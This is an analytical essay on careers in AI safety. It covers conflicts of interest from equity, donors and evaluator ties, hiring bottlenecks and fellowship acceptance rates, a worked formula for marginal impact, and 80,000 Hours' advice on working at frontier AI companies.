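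The July 2026 letter on pacing AI is broader evidence. Everyone who signed it worked at a company building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Evidently, working at these companies hasn't stopped a great many employees from worrying. But Dario Amodei signed too, so an Anthropic employee's signature doesn't show much independence from the company.

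Owning shares should affect opinions that would hurt the company, above all the opinion that it should stop. Hubinger and Marks think the danger is grave, but they continue to work at a company that is trying to build superintelligence. Marks points to less responsible competitors, as Anthropic does. People would make this argument if it were true, but also if they had been looking for a reason to stay. Zarkesh's account of altruistic colleagues who came to accept compromises is also about strategy, and those colleagues could have become more frightened of AI over the same period.

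Surveying people when they receive a job offer and again two years later, including those who turned the offer down, could help explain why staff and outsiders give different estimates. A one-time survey couldn't show whether the difference existed before the staff joined. If the joiners were less worried from the start, selection explains the difference. If they became less worried than the people who declined, something about the job changed them. Comparing employees who hold a lot of equity with similar colleagues who hold little would then help separate the effect of money from the effects of colleagues and information.

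### Donors with Anthropic shares

People at outside organisations don't usually receive shares in a frontier company, but their pay may come from such shares. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, which is Resolution's only funder and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. KSL reports that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally.

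According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, *Forbes* estimated the stake at $500 million that November and later at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, 0.8% would be $12 billion. Moskovitz says the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says they didn't literally go to his organisation.

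These answers address the suspicion of personal greed, but not the incentive that any charitable shareholder has. If Anthropic's share price fell 10%, a nonprofit with $12 billion in Anthropic shares would lose $1.2 billion and have less to give to the causes it supports. A grant-maker may never think about this, but a campaign to close Anthropic would still be asking for money from people whose future giving depends partly on Anthropic staying open.

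Coefficient Giving also has a family tie to Anthropic, because its co-founder Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. 80,000 Hours says Amodei owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. It discloses this in a footnote to its careers guide, beside a link to an article by Karnofsky on what AI companies can do about risk, but few readers will get as far as the footnote. However, the guide advises readers against most jobs at these companies, which would be surprising if the connection had decided the advice.

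The stock market listing will probably make Anthropic's money more important to outside organisations. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, but nonprofits are already preparing. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of equity and plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing value, into a public benefit fund. Much of this may go to global health or animal welfare. If even a small part goes to AI safety, Anthropic's success will fund the salaries of many researchers who have never worked there.

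These donors are likely to favour technical research over campaigns against the companies, since research is closer to their expertise and doesn't threaten their holdings. This would affect the field even if no researcher changed a conclusion, because more of them would work on the questions that attract money. A few thousand new donors could also disagree with one another, which would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving. Berger expects his organisation to grow but not to dominate.

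### Evaluators and their ties

METR has stricter funding rules than most. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, along with organisations connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into work on AI risk.

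The companies do let METR use their models for free. For the Hugging Face investigation, that free use was worth less than 1% of what METR had just raised, so the money probably matters little. Permission to use the models matters much more, because an evaluator can't do the work without it.

The rule also doesn't obviously exclude a foundation that holds Anthropic shares. The blogger Kevin Bass claimed in a post with nearly five million views that Moskovitz's stake helps to fund METR through other organisations and explains METR's "curiously positive" reviews (Protos's wording). Protos didn't verify the claim. Even if Bass is right about the money, a METR researcher's pay depends far less on Anthropic's share price than an Anthropic employee's does. METR has also criticised Anthropic's risk report, which doesn't fit Bass's explanation well.

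Friendship is a more serious problem for METR. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also houses some company staff. METR's team includes people who used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. SE Gyges notes that accounting rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. If working alongside Anthropic employees every day affects their colleagues' judgement, it could also affect the judgement of METR's researchers, six of whom now have desks in Anthropic's offices.

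*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations aren't independent of the companies at all. The writer thinks these organisations attract employees and funders who care about extinction but don't want to say so in public. Campaign groups have a financial interest too, because they compete with evaluators for some of the same donors and raise money more easily when people are alarmed.

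Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide points out that the two already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation contract if it writes a harsh report. Anthropic says that in the long run, funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources.

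On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. Under their conditions, an evaluator shouldn't belong to or answer to a frontier company, have other significant business with one, or accept any reward that depends on the evaluator's findings. Accenture doesn't meet the condition on other business. METR appears to meet them all, but they don't cover the influence of friends, donors or the wish to be given access again.

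The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide, though METR approved the final text.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that an assessor may still own shares from an earlier job at a company, or may hope to work there later. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They write that research on auditing shows such incentives bias findings towards what managers want, but they give no figures. The comparison with Arthur Andersen fits Accenture better than METR, because Anthropic doesn't pay METR.

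### How large the effects are

The financial pressure is much greater inside the companies. An average holding of $17 million or more gives an employee a personal stake in one company's success that hardly anyone at a nonprofit has. How far this changes what people believe is much less certain. Nanda's remark about himself, the people who stayed longer than they thought right, and Zarkesh's account all suggest a real effect, but this evidence comes from only a few people. The pressure doesn't sway everyone, since Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving.

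The most direct evidence about outside evaluators comes from the Hugging Face investigators, who admitted that concern about future invitations had affected some of their wording but stood by their findings. If that is typical, evaluators who depend on access soften their reports but don't reverse their conclusions. Accenture has more to lose, so its reports may deserve more suspicion. Donors' interests are more likely to affect which questions outsiders study than what they conclude.

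These incentives don't justify ignoring either side. If an Anthropic researcher says that a monitor catches 95% of attacks, her shares in the company are only a small reason to doubt her, because other people can test the claim. They are a much stronger reason to doubt her when she says that the world is safer because Anthropic is competing to build advanced AI, since she can't test that claim and could lose a lot of money by abandoning it.

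## Where one more researcher adds most

A researcher deciding whether to join a company's safety team needs to know the job's marginal value, meaning how much more the team would achieve with her than without her. The value of the whole team is how much worse things would be if everyone on it left. She can therefore be convinced that the team does excellent work, even after allowing for how its members' shares and friendships might bias their judgment, and still have no good reason to join.

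Suppose a team of 100 finds 500 dangerous flaws a year and a team of five finds 20. The large team finds more per person, five flaws against four. But if one more researcher would raise the large team's total to 501 or the small team's to 23, she would add three times as much by joining the small team. The reverse can also happen, since a researcher may get more done among colleagues who have good software and plenty of computing power than she would working almost alone.

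### Anthropic's share of the talent

Anthropic is the obvious place to ask how much one more researcher adds, because it may already employ more safety talent than anyone else. One member of the safety community claimed in early 2026 that it had more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill, up from less than half in 2024, when it was already the largest employer.

The person who made the claim didn't think this concentration of talent was clearly bad. If the best hope is for Anthropic to win the race and use its lead to develop safer methods, then the talent has to be there. But it would do harm if the company is wrong about important questions, if money or status distorts its thinking, or if it can't make good use of more people. A newcomer should worry most about the last of these.

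The claim came without figures, and the headcounts give it little support. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists about 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic out of roughly 600 in the field, or 7%. For those 40 to amount to half of the talent, the average one would have to be worth about 14 researchers elsewhere. If Anthropic has 119 safety people, as the Glass.ai search found, and the analysis is right about everyone else, each would have to be worth nearly five. That is less far-fetched, but Glass.ai's broader definition of safety work would raise the count elsewhere too. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's column, also puts OpenAI's safety team at about 200, without giving a source, which would make Anthropic's only the second largest.

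The claim could still be true if a few people produce most of the useful research. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn reports that some people in the field believe this, but he responds that it is hard to predict who those few will be. If he is right, it is also hard to tell what share of them work at Anthropic.

Readers objected less to the claim than to an accompanying remark that the safety community has no real existence outside Anthropic. One pointed out that many other safety organisations exist, and suspected that the real complaint was how friendly many of them are to Anthropic. Another wondered whether only groups close to a frontier company can now affect events, and found this plausible for technical work but false for governance, policy and public opinion. This reader added that being close to a company may increase a person's influence without making that influence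 good.

Even a share much smaller than half would matter to a newcomer who wants to get safeguards adopted. Buck Shlegeris expects such a person to add more at a company with very few safety staff than at Anthropic, though he thinks Anthropic can be a sensible choice for someone whose research other companies could use.

### Who is hard to hire

How much a newcomer adds also depends on whom the employer would have hired instead. In late 2025, MATS, a nonprofit that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. An organisation that can't spare anyone to train a recruit hires only people who need hardly any supervision, and it relies heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. BlueDot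 Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that employers struggle most to find people who can lead work independently and who care about the risk.

Job advertisements are consistent with this. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small project that collects vacancies from eight safety organisations, found 69 open jobs on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. Organisations fill many posts without advertising, so these shares are only a rough guide.

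Most newcomers therefore try to get in through a fellowship, and few succeed. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. Of these, 1,991 passed a first screening, 804 applied to particular mentors, 189 were ranked by mentors, and 126 (5.7%) received offers, compared with 33% in summer 2022. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in 2022 but 27% for its winter 2026 programme. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring. Even so, the review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, more than the whole field's estimated staff the year before.

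A low acceptance rate can mean that many rejected applicants are nearly as good as the successful ones, which makes each successful applicant easy to replace. Hobbhahn thought so in 2023, when he saw many people he considered employable turned down everywhere. But an employer may also reject hundreds of people and leave the post empty because none of them could do the job, in which case the person who finally takes it replaces nobody. The MATS interviews suggest that the first case is more common for junior researchers and the second for senior ones.

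The rate may also fall because weaker or less committed people apply. One critic of MATS said that its typical participant had become worse with each recent intake, and that half of the participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, disagreed, saying that measures of technical ability had consistently improved. Both could be partly right, since a programme can attract better engineers who have thought less about the danger. Such engineers would be good candidates for company jobs, but less useful to a nonprofit that needs somebody to choose its research questions.

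Frontier companies also have shortages. The MATS interviewees distinguished research jobs, which test new ideas, from implementation jobs, which build those ideas into the product. Implementation takes senior software skills, and the companies fill most of these jobs with engineers they already employ. Some large organisations also had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. Where such a limit applies, a recruit takes a place that somebody else would have had.

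Information security skills are even scarcer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board called for security skills, and the paper found very few programmes that teach them to people in the field.

Several of the other scarce jobs aren't research jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that research managers are particularly hard to hire, though a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. It reports an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and that they leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them. People who run training programmes say that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager or organiser may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five are suitable. They have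 an interest in saying this because they train people for these jobs, but a researcher who would enjoy managing others should take the claim seriously.

The evidence on founders is weaker. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field needs many more of them. He says applications to mentor at MATS grow by half each year while the number of working researchers grows by a quarter, and that new organisations and training programmes would close the gap. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, as the founder of one such organisation. MATS (2026) has since added a track for founders and moved to three fellowships a year.

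Critics replied that the field's most consequential founders started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, and that young people who start a "safety" company may well end up selling training environments to the frontier companies. Kidd knew of two firms that had done so, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence either way. It relies heavily on material from MATS, and the person who compiled it had worked in the field for four months, so it is a useful collection of what employers say but does not measure what the field needs.

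### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has three offers: one from a large safety team at a frontier company, one from a very small team at a more careless company, and one from a nonprofit. A simple formula can compare them:

net contribution = p(v − v₀) − h

Here p is the chance that anyone uses the work, v is the good it does if they use it, and v₀ is the good the replacement's work would do. h is the harm from speeding up AI or from making the company look more careful than it is. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

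| Job | p | v | v₀ | h | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company team | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5(10 − 8) − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Small company team | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2(10 − 2) − 0.5 = 1.1 |
| Nonprofit | 0.15 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.15(8 − 2) = 0.9 |

The large team is the most likely to use her work, but she adds more at the careless company. That company uses her work less than half as often, but it would struggle to find anyone comparable, while the large team can hire somebody almost as good. If she ignored the replacement and set v₀ to zero everywhere, she would get 4.5 for the large team, 1.5 for the small one and 1.2 for the nonprofit, even though most of that 4.5 would happen without her.

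Small changes in these estimates can change which option ranks first. If better access to the companies' models and staff raises the nonprofit's p from 0.15 to 0.25, its result rises to 1.5 and it becomes the best choice. The agreements of autumn 2026 may have improved access in a similar way for a few evaluators. If the harm from working inside, h, is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the large team's result falls to −0.5 and the small team's to 0.1. Even with p at 0.15, the nonprofit ranks above the small team once h exceeds 0.7.

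The small team's result also depends on its p. If p falls from 0.2 to 0.17, the nonprofit comes out slightly ahead. Shlegeris's and Rohin Shah's estimates of how much computing power a few worried employees could get differed by a factor of ten, so a researcher probably can't estimate p to within a few hundredths.

The formula also assumes that a company would be as likely to use the replacement's work as hers, which is doubtful if her talent lies in persuading busy engineers. It counts all of the harm against her, although the replacement might have done the same harm in the same job. If so, taking the job adds no harm, both company results rise by 0.5, and the nonprofit comes last. The formula leaves out what she learns for later jobs and where the runner-up goes, which decided the case of Ana and Ben. It also treats a small chance of preventing a catastrophe as equal to a steady series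 of minor improvements with the same average effect.

She also has to estimate the inputs herself, probably after talking to people who want to hire her. The formula is more useful for showing which estimate her decision depends on than for producing an answer. If it depends on h, she should talk to people who think the company does harm. If it depends on p, she should ask former members of the team how often the company used their work.

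### Which work, which company, which person

The inputs depend most on the type of research. The MATS interviewees thought that nobody can properly study implementation outside a frontier company, so an outsider's p is close to zero there. Theory is nearly the opposite case, since the companies neglect it and v₀ is low outside them. Testing models for dangerous behaviour used to be more clearly suited to work inside a company, but the better place now depends on whether an outside tester would work for one of the few evaluators with good access. In governance, employers especially want people who understand both the technology and how government works, and the interviewees thought that people learn how government works mainly by working in it.

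80,000 Hours and Shlegeris seem to disagree about which companies to join. 80,000 Hours thinks it much better to work for a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams to address them, while Shlegeris thinks an extra person has more to do where few people work on those risks. They weigh different terms of the formula. At a careless company, v₀ is low because hardly anyone else would do the work, but p is probably low too, and h is probably higher. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people, so a recruit there might be the only person working on her problem and have nobody to help her get her work adopted.

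This conflict mostly doesn't apply to security work. If that work is worth doing even at an irresponsible company, a security engineer can go where the protection is worst. By contrast, according to 80,000 Hours, a communications job does good only if the company deserves help.

Seniority matters partly because senior people can create places for others. Suppose the nonprofit in the example could take on three juniors if an experienced researcher joined to supervise them, and each junior would contribute 0.3. Her move would then be worth 1.8 instead of 0.9. She could also train people at a company, but a large company team is less likely to be short of supervisors.

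A junior researcher's first job probably has little direct effect wherever she takes it. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks that what she learns can matter more than what she achieves, and it rates the frontier companies among the best places to learn. If she has offers from a crowded company team that will train her and an understaffed nonprofit that won't, she might reasonably choose the company, even if the formula favours the nonprofit.

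That advice assumes the skills will keep their value. The organisations MATS interviewed mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on somebody else's research programme, but they expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it. Most of the technical organisations expect to place more value within two years on people who can start a new line of research. Interviewees said senior engineers already get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code, which juniors often accept and somebody has to rewrite later. A junior should therefore ask whether a job will teach her to choose problems and judge results, as well as to produce results faster.

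The value of a company job also depends on whether the researcher would leave if it proved too harmful. Suppose the researcher in the example thinks h at the small company is equally likely to turn out to be 0.5 or 1.5. If she would stay in either case, she can expect (1.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6, which is worse than the nonprofit's 0.9. If she would move to the nonprofit as soon as she found that h was 1.5, she can expect (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1.0, which is slightly better than the nonprofit. This calculation ignores the harm she does before she notices, and it assumes that she would recognise the harm, which is harder for someone whose pay and friendships depend on the company.

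### Changing sides

Most people can revisit this choice. Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that new safety organisations keep very little talent from frontier companies, because their staff can move later and the companies have enough money, status and computing power to attract almost anyone they want. A researcher who starts outside therefore keeps most of her later options, unless she wants an implementation job that the company would give to one of its own engineers.

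Researchers also often leave companies, as Irving and Brundage did, and their experience can be very valuable to a government. But 80,000 Hours warns that governments and evaluators, which particularly value independence, may worry about a candidate's history with a company, especially if she still owns shares in it. Someone who plans to join an evaluator after three years at Anthropic should first find out what the evaluator would require her to do with her shares.

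Because the companies prefer internal candidates, a person who can't get a safety job might be tempted to take one that makes models more powerful and hope to transfer. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who defends such jobs. The adviser argues that one more person increases the effort to advance AI by about 1/6,000, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. The adviser adds that safety has much more to gain from somebody who learns the field and may later lead part of it.

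The fraction is too reassuring because it counts every conference author equally, when a good engineer on a frontier company's training team probably does far more to advance AI than a typical author. 80,000 Hours is also wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse unethical work. It recommends trying hard to gain the same experience elsewhere, though it doesn't rule out ever taking a slightly harmful job as a step towards a better one. The hoped-for transfer may also never come, and a person could spend years in the harmful job. Safety researchers can also drift away from safety work, and 80,000 Hours tells them to act if a company changes their role so that it no longer has the effect they wanted.

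### 80,000 Hours' verdict

80,000 Hours concludes that whether to work at a frontier AI company is "complicated". It believes that a job at one is the best available way for some of its readers to do good, but that other jobs at the same companies might be extremely harmful. It based this view partly on three surveys of people it considers experts, and says many of the considerations remain highly debated.

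Its conditions concern the job, the company and the applicant. The job should aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk, unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leaders. She should judge the company mainly by actions that require it to give something up. She should also understand the risks very well, think for herself, follow strict security practices and be ready to leave. If the job depends on persuading others, she needs good social skills.

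80,000 Hours doesn't think changing a company's culture should be a main reason to join. Employees can raise ethical concerns, particularly at a small company, but this will often make no difference or even backfire. Colleagues listen more to criticism from people who are very good at their jobs, so 80,000 Hours suggests that employees spend almost all their working time on doing their jobs well. Someone who joins mainly to argue with the leadership is therefore likely to be disappointed, and may do less good than someone who builds a working AI monitor.

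80,000 Hours also says people can find good work and training outside the companies, with less risk of doing harm or changing their values in ways they would regret. It doesn't claim this work is always as effective, since the companies control the technology.

The guide's main text dates from August 2024, although it includes a few later details. It was written before Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and before any frontier company gave evaluators employee-level access. Its conditions are less dated than its descriptions of particular companies. For example, it cites ratings from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch that ranked Anthropic first on avoiding extreme risks, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. Somebody with an offer in late 2026 would need to compare the companies again.
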